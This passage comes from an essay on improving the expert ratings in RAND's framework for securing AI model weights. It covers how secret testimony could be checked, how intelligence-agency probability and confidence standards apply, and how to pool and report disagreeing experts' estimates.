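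The process can take a long time, and the outcome is hard to predict. The Federation of American Scientists describes an annual report to Congress on the number of people with security clearances. The report was complete in October 2017, but a dispute within the intelligence community about some of the agency statistics delayed its release indefinitely, although the 2015 report had contained the same kind of detail. Ratings that depend on current AI capabilities could be out of date before such a dispute ended.

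Reviewers also look for secrets rather than mistakes, so their approval means that an explanation is safe to publish but doesn't confirm that it is true.

### Analysts who check the evidence

Researchers could have two or three analysts with security clearances question each witness separately, rather than clear a whole panel. For each secret case, the analysts would ask how the witness learned of it, how well the target was defended and whether the witness knows of failed attempts. They would then compare the answers to count the distinct cases.

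The analysts' public finding could be as short as "three witnesses, one case". In the earlier example, that would lower the probability from 94 to 50 percent without revealing anything about the attack. Readers would still have to trust them, but a few people with a defined task and no stake in the ratings are easier to hold responsible than anonymous witnesses.

The analysts need access to each witness's material, which may belong to different agencies. An American clearance presumably wouldn't cover another country's secrets, so analysts who hold one might be unable to check some of the foreign testimony that makes a panel more independent. The analysts also need to start while the researchers can still identify the witnesses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deleted their recordings after transcribing and verifying them, and anonymised individual responses before analysis. This protected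 the participants but would make it harder to trace a rating to its evidence.

When the reasons are company secrets, the analysts could sign non-disclosure agreements with several developers and count incidents across all of them. They could then publish the total without saying which company suffered which attack.

### Marking the ratings

The easiest remedy is to mark every rating in the matrix that depends on unpublished testimony, since this requires no security clearances. Researchers should mark ratings that testimony lowered as well as those it raised. If marking a single rating would reveal too much, they could mark a whole category of attacks instead.

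Researchers could then work out the security requirements twice, with and without the testimony. Suppose an attack scores 2 for OC4 because of what two officials said, and would otherwise score 1. Under RAND's rule, protection against the attack would be required from SL4 if their testimony is counted, and otherwise only from SL5 or not at all. The developer can reasonably accept the officials' word if the protection is a cheap change to a building still in design, but has good reason to ask that a cleared analyst check the testimony first if it means rebuilding a data centre.

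## What would intelligence-agency standards add to the ratings?

Under intelligence-agency standards, experts would record, along with each score, how sure they are and why, what kind of sources they used, what they assumed and what would change their minds. Developers could then see which ratings apply to their own situation and which need testing before they spend money based on them. The standards would do less to improve accuracy, because they govern how analysts write a judgment and can't guarantee that it is right.

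### One phrase, odds from 20 to 80 percent

In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was on the board that had approved the estimate, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

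Kent and a colleague tried to give such phrases fixed meanings. They started with 11 expressions, decided the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support, and settled on five, from "almost certainly not" (about 7 percent) to "almost certain" (about 93 percent). They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate. RAND's matrix has no equivalent, so an expert who thinks an attack could work but can't judge the odds has to choose a number or skip the cell.

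A survey published by the CIA tested how widely people shared these meanings. The 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers who replied largely agreed about "likely" and "probable", but not about "possible", "might" or "we believe". The policy officers consistently took the expressions to mean lower odds than the analysts did, as the State Department had in 1951.

RAND avoided this problem in the matrix by giving each score a numerical range. But it defined the security levels in words. A system at SL3, for example, "can likely thwart" criminal groups and insiders. If "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, as it now does for American agencies, 20 to 45 percent of such attacks would still succeed. Some readers probably expect far fewer to succeed.

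### The American and British scales

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the American intelligence agencies. Its Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets rules for their reports, and later amendments require analysts to train in those rules every year. The directive divides probability into seven bands and specifies which terms analysts should use for each.

British agencies have a similar scale, which Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, first developed in the early 2000s. The current version is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British analysts.

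The table shows roughly how the two scales line up with RAND's scores.

| RAND score | American terms | British terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (up to 20%) | Almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%) | Remote chance (up to about 5%), highly unlikely (10–20%) |
| 2 (20–40%) | Unlikely (20–45%) | Unlikely (25–35%) |
| 3 (40–60%) | Roughly even chance (45–55%), plus parts of the bands on either side | Realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%), plus the bottom of "likely" |
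| 4 (60–80%) | Likely (55–80%) | Likely or probable (55–75%) |
| 5 (above 80%) | Very likely (80–95%), almost certain (95–99%) | Highly likely (80–90%), almost certain (95% to just under 100%) |

Both scales split RAND's lowest band in two. An American analyst would call a 3 percent chance "almost no chance" and a 15 percent chance "very unlikely", a difference that matters to a developer expecting many attempts.

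The British scale also leaves gaps between its bands. One gap, from 20 to 25 percent, begins where RAND starts to count an attack as feasible. An expert who thinks the chance is about 22 percent has to choose between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely", and so has to think about the one distinction that can change a security requirement.

### Likelihood and confidence

Directive 203 separates how likely an event is from how much confidence the analyst has in the basis for that judgment. Confidence depends on the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts may not put both in one sentence, such as "We have high confidence that the attack is unlikely", because readers might confuse them.

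The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which turned out to be badly wrong, was one of several that used terms for confidence without explaining them, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether reports expressed uncertainty properly, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007.

Two experts can give the same probability and have very different grounds for it. Suppose both give an attack a 30 percent chance, a score of 2. The first has seen 20 comparable attempts, six of which succeeded. The second has only general knowledge, which is worth about as much as seeing two attempts. A developer then stages ten attacks. Each expert's new estimate is:

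(0.3 × *n* + successes) ÷ (*n* + 10)

Here *n* is the number of attempts that the expert's earlier knowledge is worth.

| Staged attacks that succeed | First expert (*n* = 20) | Second expert (*n* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 23%, a score of 2 | 13%, a score of 1 |
| 7 of 10 | 43%, a score of 3 | 63%, a score of 4 |

The second expert's score is more likely to change a requirement after a few tests. So if protection against the attack is expensive and a realistic test is possible, a developer should test a low-confidence rating before acting on it.

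British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low based on the information they had, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. RAND's matrix marks fast-changing attacks, which covers part of the last factor, but it records nothing about the first two.

### Sources, assumptions and changes of mind

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite each source that a judgment depends on and to describe anything that affects the source's quality, such as its access, motives, expertise or possible bias. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of the evidence as a whole, including its strengths and weaknesses, the most important sources and where they conflict.

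Under the rules, a source can be a person, so they could apply to a panel of experts. An agency that relies on a phone conversation has to keep a record of it for at least a year. Researchers who kept such records could go back to an expert's reasons if someone disputed a rating.

But the directive requires agencies to remove the sourcing from any report they intend to publish. The public therefore sees less of the evidence behind an American intelligence report than behind RAND's study, which cites many public cases. A research panel should copy the rules for internal reports and publish as much of the sourcing as secrecy allows.

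Directive 203 also requires analysts to state any assumption an argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, the report should name events that would alter the judgment (indicators). It should also explain how its main judgments differ from earlier ones. Under this last rule, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have had to explain why attacks through people were rated highly feasible for amateurs in 2026 after scoring 1 in 2024.

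Both directives still appear in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived official list, with a note that intelligence policies are under review.

### A side-channel rating in the new form

RAND gave side-channel attacks a score of 2 for OC4, the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions. Under the two directives, the entry could read:

> In 2024, a single OC4 operation against an average technology company with SL1 protections is unlikely (20 to 40 percent) to obtain, through a side channel, information that directly helps it steal model weights. Confidence in this judgment is low because the experts disagreed widely and states rarely disclose such operations. The judgment draws on published research into the signals that electronic equipment gives off, historical accounts of state programmes, and expert opinion. There is no documented theft of model weights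 by this route. The main assumption is that the attackers can place a sensor close enough to machines that handle useful secrets. If they can't, success is very unlikely (5 to 20 percent). The estimate would rise if testers recovered a working encryption key from outside a typical server room, and fall if they repeatedly failed with a sensor right beside the machines.

The range, the target and the disagreement come from RAND's study. The other details are examples of what its researchers could have written.

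A developer can learn from the score alone that protection against these attacks belongs in SL4. The longer entry helps it judge whether the rating applies to its own building. If the servers are deep inside a site that outsiders can't approach, the main assumption may be false, and the developer may need less shielding. The assumption is more plausible if the developer shares an office block with other companies. The entry also suggests a test that could settle part of the disagreement.

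Experts may still choose a poor assumption or leave out an important one. Two experts who agree on 30 percent may also be assuming different things, and researchers should record that difference rather than hide it in a single entry. Writing 190 entries like this would take a long time, so researchers could start with the 56 cells where a one-point shift could change a requirement.

### Words or numbers?

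The British guidance uses words so that readers don't mistake a judgment for a precise measurement, since most intelligence isn't based on quantitative data. Levin (2025), in *Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments*, goes further and questions whether probability suits such judgments at all.

Levin gives the example of a man who went to four of the last 17 parties he was invited to, which suggests a 24 percent chance that he will go to the next one. But he went to three of the five parties given by his wife's friends and none of the seven given by his colleagues, so the chance could be 60 percent or zero, depending on the host. If a colleague invites him on a road trip for the first time, there is no record to use. Levin proposes that analysts map out their arguments and judge how certain the reasoning makes them, separately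 from the probability they report to the reader.

Rating a state operation against an AI developer poses the same problem as predicting the road trip. A map of the reasons would show other experts where to object, but the developer also needs some idea of the odds to decide whether to pay for protection.

There is also evidence that numbers carry useful information about unusual events. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts about world politics to coarser values that matched common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the finer distinctions reflected real knowledge. However, these forecasters were in a tournament and got feedback that security experts rarely receive.

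The loss depends on the width of the bands. If a well-calibrated expert believes the chance is *p*, but the reader sees only a band and assumes its midpoint *m*, the expected Brier score gets worse by (*p* − *m*)². For probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, RAND's five bands would worsen the score by 0.0033 on average. The seven American bands would worsen it by almost as much, because two of them are 25 points wide. Switching from RAND's scores to the American terms would therefore add little precision overall, since ratings near 0, 50 and 100 percent would become more precise but those in the two wide bands would become less precise. Experts could avoid the loss, and still show that they were unsure, by giving a percentage with a range.

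In January 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main types of report, according to another article published by the CIA.

Numbers also make it easier to check the judgments later. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, comments on a study that compared intelligence reports with a prediction market. Before anyone could score the reports, five analysts who hadn't written them had to infer probabilities from the wording. They did so after giving their own forecasts on the same questions, which may have influenced how they read the reports. If a panel publishes percentages, nobody has to infer them.

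### Comparing rival explanations

Under Directive 203, analysts should consider other plausible explanations, especially when uncertainty is high. One way to do this is the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method associated with the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst lists the possible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and looks for the explanation that the evidence contradicts least.

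Suppose no employee of an AI developer has ever reported being offered a bribe. There are at least three possible explanations: nobody has offered one, employees have refused bribes without telling anyone, or someone has accepted. The lack of reports doesn't help to choose between them. If the company stages 20 offers and 19 employees report them, quiet refusals become much less plausible, but the other two explanations remain.

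The method could stop an expert from treating the lack of reports as proof that bribery doesn't work. But it doesn't estimate how likely each remaining explanation is, so it can't produce a feasibility rating.

There is little evidence that such methods improve intelligence analysis. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, explain that the methods' effect on quality remains unclear because analysts rarely use them, despite their prominence in training. It would be reasonable to use the method to prepare questions for a panel, but not to give a rating more weight because an expert used it.

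### A British assessment of AI and cyberattacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applies the British scale to a related subject in its 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The assessment combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. Its 2024 predecessor, *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, includes the scale so that readers can look up terms such as "realistic possibility".

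ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* quotes the first two judgments below, and Startups Magazine reports the third.

| Judgment | Stated likelihood | What makes it easy or hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using AI to support their existing tactics | Almost certainly (95% to just under 100%) | Easy: a few documented cases would confirm it |
| This will increase the volume and impact of the threat up to 2027 | Highly likely (80–90%) | Harder: the reader needs a baseline and a way to separate AI's effect from other causes |
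| Without significant improvements in defence, critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 | Realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%) | Hardest: people could disagree about "significant" and "more vulnerable" |

The two judgments about the period up to 2027 have an advantage over RAND's ratings because they are forecasts with a stated end year. Under PHIA's (2025) common standards for British analysts, a judgment should be falsifiable and contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe.

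The third judgment meets that rule in form but would probably fail the clarity test. If defences improve a little and critical systems still become more vulnerable, readers could argue about whether the condition was met. The judgment would be easier to check if it named the systems and specified how often a particular team of testers should be able to break into them by December 2027.

Readers also can't examine the classified evidence. They can compare the judgments with public incidents, but they can't tell whether a secret case or a published paper influenced the wording more. And since the three judgments concern cyberattacks in general, a developer can't use them in place of a rating for an attack on model weights.

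### Does a well-written judgment turn out right more often?

There is some evidence that more rigorous assessments are more likely to be right. Manger and van der Weide studied 105 assessments that Dutch military analysts wrote during their training between 2018 and 2023. They scored each assessment against the standards in Directive 203 and compared the scores with what later happened. Assessments that predicted successfully were more rigorous than those that failed and those that put the chance at 50–50. But rigour had only a weak correlation with how precise the probabilities were.

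This doesn't show that following the standards made the predictions better. More able trainees may have both written more careful reports and made better forecasts. To separate the two explanations, researchers could randomly assign experts to give either bare scores or full entries for the same staged attacks, then compare their accuracy.

Reviewers also disagree about whether a report meets the standards. Manger and van der Weide cite research in which individual reviewers agreed poorly when using the official rating scale, while groups of three agreed well. A panel on weight theft should therefore have more than one person check its entries.

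In February 2026, the CIA retracted or revised 19 reports after an outside board reviewed hundreds of them. The agency said it wanted to remove bias. A former senior intelligence officer read the three reports that the CIA released and disagreed, writing in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that they found no fundamental flaws in how the analysts had worked. Intelligence-agency standards leave this much room for judgment, so applying them to the ratings can't settle whether a rating is biased.

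Not everyone who is supposed to follow the standards learns them. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2023), which audits the Pentagon, found that new analysts at several organisations, including US Cyber Command, had received no training in Directive 203 during the COVID-19 pandemic.

A harder problem is that agencies often review how a judgment was written instead of measuring whether it was accurate. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, report that many people in the intelligence community resist scientific measurement of accuracy and prefer critical review. Such a review could easily have approved the estimates from the Baltic cyber defence exercise, which were far too high for single attempts. The experts could have listed their sources, assumptions and indicators without making their estimates more accurate.

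## How should disagreement be combined and recorded?

Researchers should find out why experts disagree before combining their answers, because an average makes sense only if the experts disagree about facts. Researchers should also pool probabilities instead of scores from 1 to 5, and publish the spread of the answers beside the result. Neither RAND study published the spread for any rating. Both describe in words which subjects divided the experts, so readers know that side-channel attacks were controversial, but not how many experts objected to the score.

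### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

The experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report disagreed more about the capabilities of states than about those of weaker attackers. Side-channel attacks and large-scale access to unknown software flaws were among the subjects that divided them most. Most agreed that nobody could be sure about AI-specific attacks such as model extraction.

The scale may explain part of the agreement about weaker attackers. In the matrix, 28 of the 38 attack vectors score 1 for OC1, and 23 score 1 for OC2. This lowest band is so wide that experts could give the same score even if their estimates of a small chance differed greatly.

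At the other end, 20 vectors score 5 for OC5. If those scores are rounded averages, at most one in eight raters can have given any one of them a 1. The deepest disagreements about top-priority state operations are therefore probably about the other 18 vectors.

A middling score could mean that the experts are all unsure or that they disagree. If ten experts all say they can't judge model extraction, more discussion won't help much, and RAND called for more research on these attacks. If five are sure it works and five are sure it doesn't, discussion may help, because some of them may know something the others don't.

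When feedback on the security benchmarks conflicted, RAND looked for reasonable compromises without a fixed formula. It warns that not every expert supports every recommendation, but doesn't say how many opposed any of them.

In the 2026 study of know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found broad agreement on the benchmarks for the lowest two levels, on the danger from insiders, and on compartmentalisation (dividing up sensitive know-how so that few people have access to all of it). The main split by background was over advanced physical protection, which intelligence specialists mostly supported and some cybersecurity specialists doubted. Measures that would seriously reduce productivity were also highly controversial.

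### What one score hides

Very different sets of ratings can produce the same score, and nearly identical sets can produce different ones.

| Experts' ratings | Mean | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1.6 | 2 |

In the first row, everyone thinks the attack works about half the time. In the second, half the panel thinks it rarely works and the other half thinks it nearly always does, so nobody holds the view the matrix would show. A developer could learn a lot from a test in the second case, because the result would contradict half the experts.

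The third row matters more for security requirements. Because the score is 1, a developer preparing for this class of attacker would not have to protect against the attack, although one expert in five gives it a 40 to 60 percent chance. If that expert chose 4 instead of 3, as in the last row, the developer would have to protect against it. The mean is the same whether the lone expert misunderstood the question or is the only one who has seen such an attack.

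### Why averaging scores is doubtful

Scores on an ordinal scale show only order. A 4 is higher than a 2, but not necessarily twice as high, so an average of such scores may have no clear meaning.

Risk matrices are tables that combine a rating for how often something happens with a rating for how bad it would be. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that they can give identical ratings to very different risks and sometimes rate the smaller risk higher. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent. Two users can also give the same risk opposite ratings because the categories need interpretation. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems, including doing arithmetic with ordinal scores, and recommends fully quantitative methods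 instead.

RAND's matrix avoids some of these problems. It rates only the chance of success, not the harm, and each score covers a range of 20 percentage points. Averaging the scores is therefore roughly the same as averaging the midpoints of their ranges. For example, a mean score of 1.4 corresponds to an 18 percent chance of success.

But the experts' actual estimates may be far from the midpoints. These two panels would both give the ratings 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3:

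| Experts' estimates | Mean probability | Score based on the mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 50% | 11.6% | 1 |
| 18%, 18%, 18%, 18%, 50% | 24.4% | 2 |

If the researchers have only the ratings, they can't recover the percentages behind them, so they can't tell that the second panel's estimates justify a requirement. If they have the percentages, they can pool them first and convert them into ratings afterward. Cox recommends using risk matrices only with caution and with a careful explanation of the judgments behind them.

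### Three ways to pool probabilities

The simplest rule is the mean. Another is the median. A third is the geometric mean of odds, which works as follows:

1. Convert each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A 20 percent chance becomes 0.25, or 1 to 4.
2. Multiply the *n* experts' odds and take the *n*th root.
3. Convert the result, *o*, back into a probability, *o* ÷ (1 + *o*).

The table shows how the three rules combine the five estimates from the Delphi example, in which a criminal group tries to get an agent hired by an AI developer. It also shows what happens if one expert gives a more extreme estimate. The scores are in brackets.

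| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 15, 60, 70 | 32% (2) | 15% (1) | 25% (2) |
| **0.1**, 10, 15, 60, 70 | 31% (2) | 15% (1) | 13% (1) |
| 5, 10, 15, 60, **99** | 38% (2) | 15% (1) | 41% (3) |

Neither change affects the median. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends using the median to reduce the influence of outliers. This helps when an outlier comes from a misreading, as one probably did in the pilot study of AI-assisted malware. But it is harmful if the two high estimates come from the only people who have investigated such cases, because the median would be the same if they had said 16 percent.

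The mean uses every expert's estimate and moves only slightly when one expert changes theirs from 5 percent to 0.1 percent. But it can fall where no expert's estimate lies. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* cites a result that, in a simple mathematical model, weighted averages are unsatisfactory when experts' estimates are far apart, as early estimates of climate change were.

The geometric mean of odds is the rule most sensitive to estimates near 0 or 100 percent. An expert who says 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent nearly halves the result, and a single overconfident expert who says exactly zero makes it zero, whatever the others think. Researchers who use this rule should therefore set a minimum estimate, such as 1 percent, and check how much the result depends on that minimum.

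### Which rule is right?

The right rule depends on why the experts' answers differ. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out the conditions under which each rule gives the correct probability, then simulated the cost of using the wrong one. In their simulations, a gambler has estimates from two sources and bets according to a combined probability. The table shows how much money the gambler would typically have after ten bets, compared with someone who used the correct rule. (The percentages are calculated from the published losses per bet.)

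| Situation | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question has two possible meanings, and each source answers a different one | 100% | 99% | 55% |
| The sources have separate evidence about the same question | 54% | 62% | 100% |
| The sources have separate evidence but both exaggerate, giving odds of 9 to 1 when they should say 3 to 1 | 90% | 100% | 44% |

Multiplying the odds treats each estimate as new evidence. This is correct in the second situation, where the sources start from even odds and learn different things, but it performs badly in the other two. The mean and the geometric mean of odds are safer when nobody knows which situation applies. The geometric mean is also correct if both sources repeat the same evidence, as may be the case for security experts who have read the same reports.

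The simulations show that the choice of rule matters for RAND's scale. With two sources, the three rules always give probabilities on the same side of 50 percent, so they lead to the same decision at that threshold. But they can disagree about whether the probability is above 20 percent, where an attack starts to count as feasible. In one simulation with a 20 percent threshold, pooling with an unsuitable rule increased the avoidable loss from the decisions by about 10 percent. The simulations used only two sources and artificial questions, so they can't show how well the rules work for a panel of security experts.

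For weight theft, the mean is a reasonable default, since it can't give one expert a veto and it still works if some experts understood the question differently. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the answers, and report whether another rule would have changed a requirement. (If they have tested the experts on seed questions, they could also give the more accurate ones more weight.)

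### Should the result be more extreme than the average?

A group can have good reason to be more certain than any of its members. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see one toss land heads, and each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds. If they saw the same toss, their combined estimate should also be two-thirds. If they saw different tosses, it should be three-quarters, but any average of their estimates would still be two-thirds.

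Forecasting researchers therefore sometimes move the pooled estimate further from its starting point, which is called extremizing. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) notes that extremizing has made group forecasts more accurate in practice. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes taking the geometric mean of odds and then extremizing as a state-of-the-art method, but warns that plain averages are sensible when the experts' evidence largely overlaps. Extremizing doesn't always help, but a small amount is more likely to improve a pooled forecast than to worsen it, according to a mathematical result in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015).

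Whether a pooled forecast should be adjusted up or down depends on the base rate. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20 percent of days. If forecasters on average give tomorrow a 30 percent chance of rain, they have seen signs of rain, so the pooled forecast should be raised above 30 percent, even though that average is below 50 percent.

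Pushing a pooled estimate away from the base rate requires knowing that rate, and nobody knows it for most attacks on AI developers. Suppose the push multiplies the estimate's distance from the base rate, measured in log odds, by 1.5. If such attacks usually succeed 10 percent of the time, this moderate push raises the five experts' pooled estimate from 25 percent to about 36 percent. If they usually succeed 40 percent of the time, the same push lowers the estimate to about 18 percent, which reduces its score from 2 to 1. Researchers should leave the estimate alone unless they have a defensible base rate and know that the experts relied on separate evidence.

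### Four reasons for disagreement

Pooling suits disagreements about facts. Other disagreements need a clearer question, separate ratings or a decision by the developer.

| What the experts disagree about | Example | What the researchers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Can a sensor in the next room pick up an encryption key? | Let the experts exchange evidence, then pool their answers |
| The meaning of the question | Does learning where the weights are stored count as success? | Rewrite the question and ask again |
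| The attacker | Is the OC3 attacker an employee or an outside gang? | Publish a rating for each |
| Values | Is better protection worth slower research? | Report the positions and leave the choice to the developer |

Tammet and colleagues show that if experts have read a question in two ways, the mean is the correct answer for someone who doesn't know which reading applies. But researchers can ask the experts which reading they used. A developer that knows which reading fits its situation needs the answer for that reading rather than the mean.

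Experts may also have different techniques in mind. Suppose two experts each give side-channel attacks a 15 percent chance, but one is thinking of power consumption and the other of sound. They appear to agree, and their average gets a score of 1. But if an operation can try both techniques and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 28 percent, which gets a score of 2. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 15 percent, if both techniques work against exactly the same targets, to 30 percent, if they never work against the same target.

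The 2026 dispute about productivity was mostly about values. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts generally agreed that strong security was both necessary and expensive, though some stressed the need and others the expense. They differed over whether the protection was worth it for a particular organisation. Averaging their ratings would hide a choice that the organisation's leaders have to make.

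The dispute about physical protection probably involved both facts and values, since participants questioned whether the measures were necessary and whether they were worth the cost. Researchers could separate the two by first asking each group how likely a state is to succeed if the building has no shielding. If the intelligence group says 40 percent and the cybersecurity group says 5, they disagree about facts and should compare evidence. If both say 25 percent, the remaining disagreement is about how much to spend.

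### Formal dissent in the 2002 Iraq estimate

American intelligence agencies have a way to record disagreement without averaging it. In the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The estimate also printed the objection of the State Department's intelligence bureau, under the bureau's name, that the activities the agencies had detected did not make a compelling case.

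The Energy Department's dissent was narrower. Other agencies thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the department judged that the tubes probably had another purpose. It still agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Air Force intelligence rejected the claim that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons.

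After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no revived nuclear programme. Before the war, a reader of the full estimate could have seen which agencies had doubts, what they doubted and why. A mean probability would have hidden these doubts. The Energy Department's would have been especially easy to miss, because it agreed with the majority's conclusion but rejected an important part of the evidence. A panel on weight theft should therefore let experts accept a score but dispute the reason for it.

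But a printed dissent is useful only to people who see it. The same month, the government published a shorter version that left out the State Department's broader objection and mentioned only that some specialists disagreed about the tubes. The majority view also remained the main judgment, so readers in a hurry could stop there and miss the dissent.

Dissent also cannot reveal an error that everyone shares. US intelligence agencies agreed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles of either.

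### The missing 2026 scores

Readers of the 2026 study can't check any of its ratings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the full scores are in Appendix D, but that appendix covers compartmentalisation, and none of the study's tables lists the scores. There should be 220 scores, one for each combination of the 44 attack vectors and five classes of attacker. The gap scores are also missing.

The study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues came out on 20 July 2026, and its web page showed no correction on 26 August. The omission may be an editing mistake, and it would be easy to fix. RAND revised its 2024 study after publication to correct the formatting and add material to an appendix.

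Until the scores are published, readers have only general statements, for example, that amateurs would find it much harder to compromise a hardware supplier than to exploit the software supply chain. They can't tell how much harder, or whether the panel's specialists agreed.

### A rating that shows the disagreement

The table below shows what researchers could publish for one cell of the matrix, side-channel attacks by OC4. The answers are invented. Five experts from traditional cybersecurity put the chance of success at 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 percent, and four from intelligence put it at 25, 35, 50 and 65 percent.

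| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raters | 9 of 20 panel members; 6 answered "I don't know" and 5 skipped the question |
| Number of ratings from 1 to 5 | 5, 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| Pooled estimate (mean) | 24%, a score of 2 |
| Other pooling rules | Median 15%; geometric mean of odds 18%; both score 1 |
| Middle half of the answers | 8% to 35% |
| Cybersecurity background (5 people) | Mean 8%, range 3% to 15% |
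| Intelligence background (4 people) | Mean 44%, range 25% to 65% |
| Main reason for low estimates | The sensor has to be so close to the machines that guards would find it |
| Main reason for high estimates | States can hide sensors in equipment that the company buys |
| Type of disagreement | Factual, after the experts confirmed that they meant the same target and outcome |
| Effect on requirements | Protection enters at SL4 with the mean, and at SL5 with either of the other rules |

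Five of the nine raters did not think the attack feasible, but a reader who saw only the score of 2 would assume that most of the panel did. Because ratings differed by background, the result also depends on whom the researchers recruited. If the panel had included seven people from cybersecurity and two from intelligence, with the same average view in each group, the mean would have been 16 percent and the score 1.

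Given the two reasons, the researchers can investigate whether the developer would find a sensor hidden in new equipment. If its inspections reliably find such sensors, the high estimates lose much of their support.

To protect small groups, researchers could publish a split only if each group has at least three members, and combine professions when a group is smaller. They should let dissenters check the wording of their reason, since a summary by someone who disagrees may weaken it. If the reason is secret, researchers can note that in the entry.

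Researchers could fill in the whole table for the 56 cells where a one-point change could alter a requirement. For the rest, they could publish only how many experts gave each rating from 1 to 5. Those five counts fit in a cell of the matrix and are enough to distinguish a panel that agrees on 3 from one split between 1 and 5.
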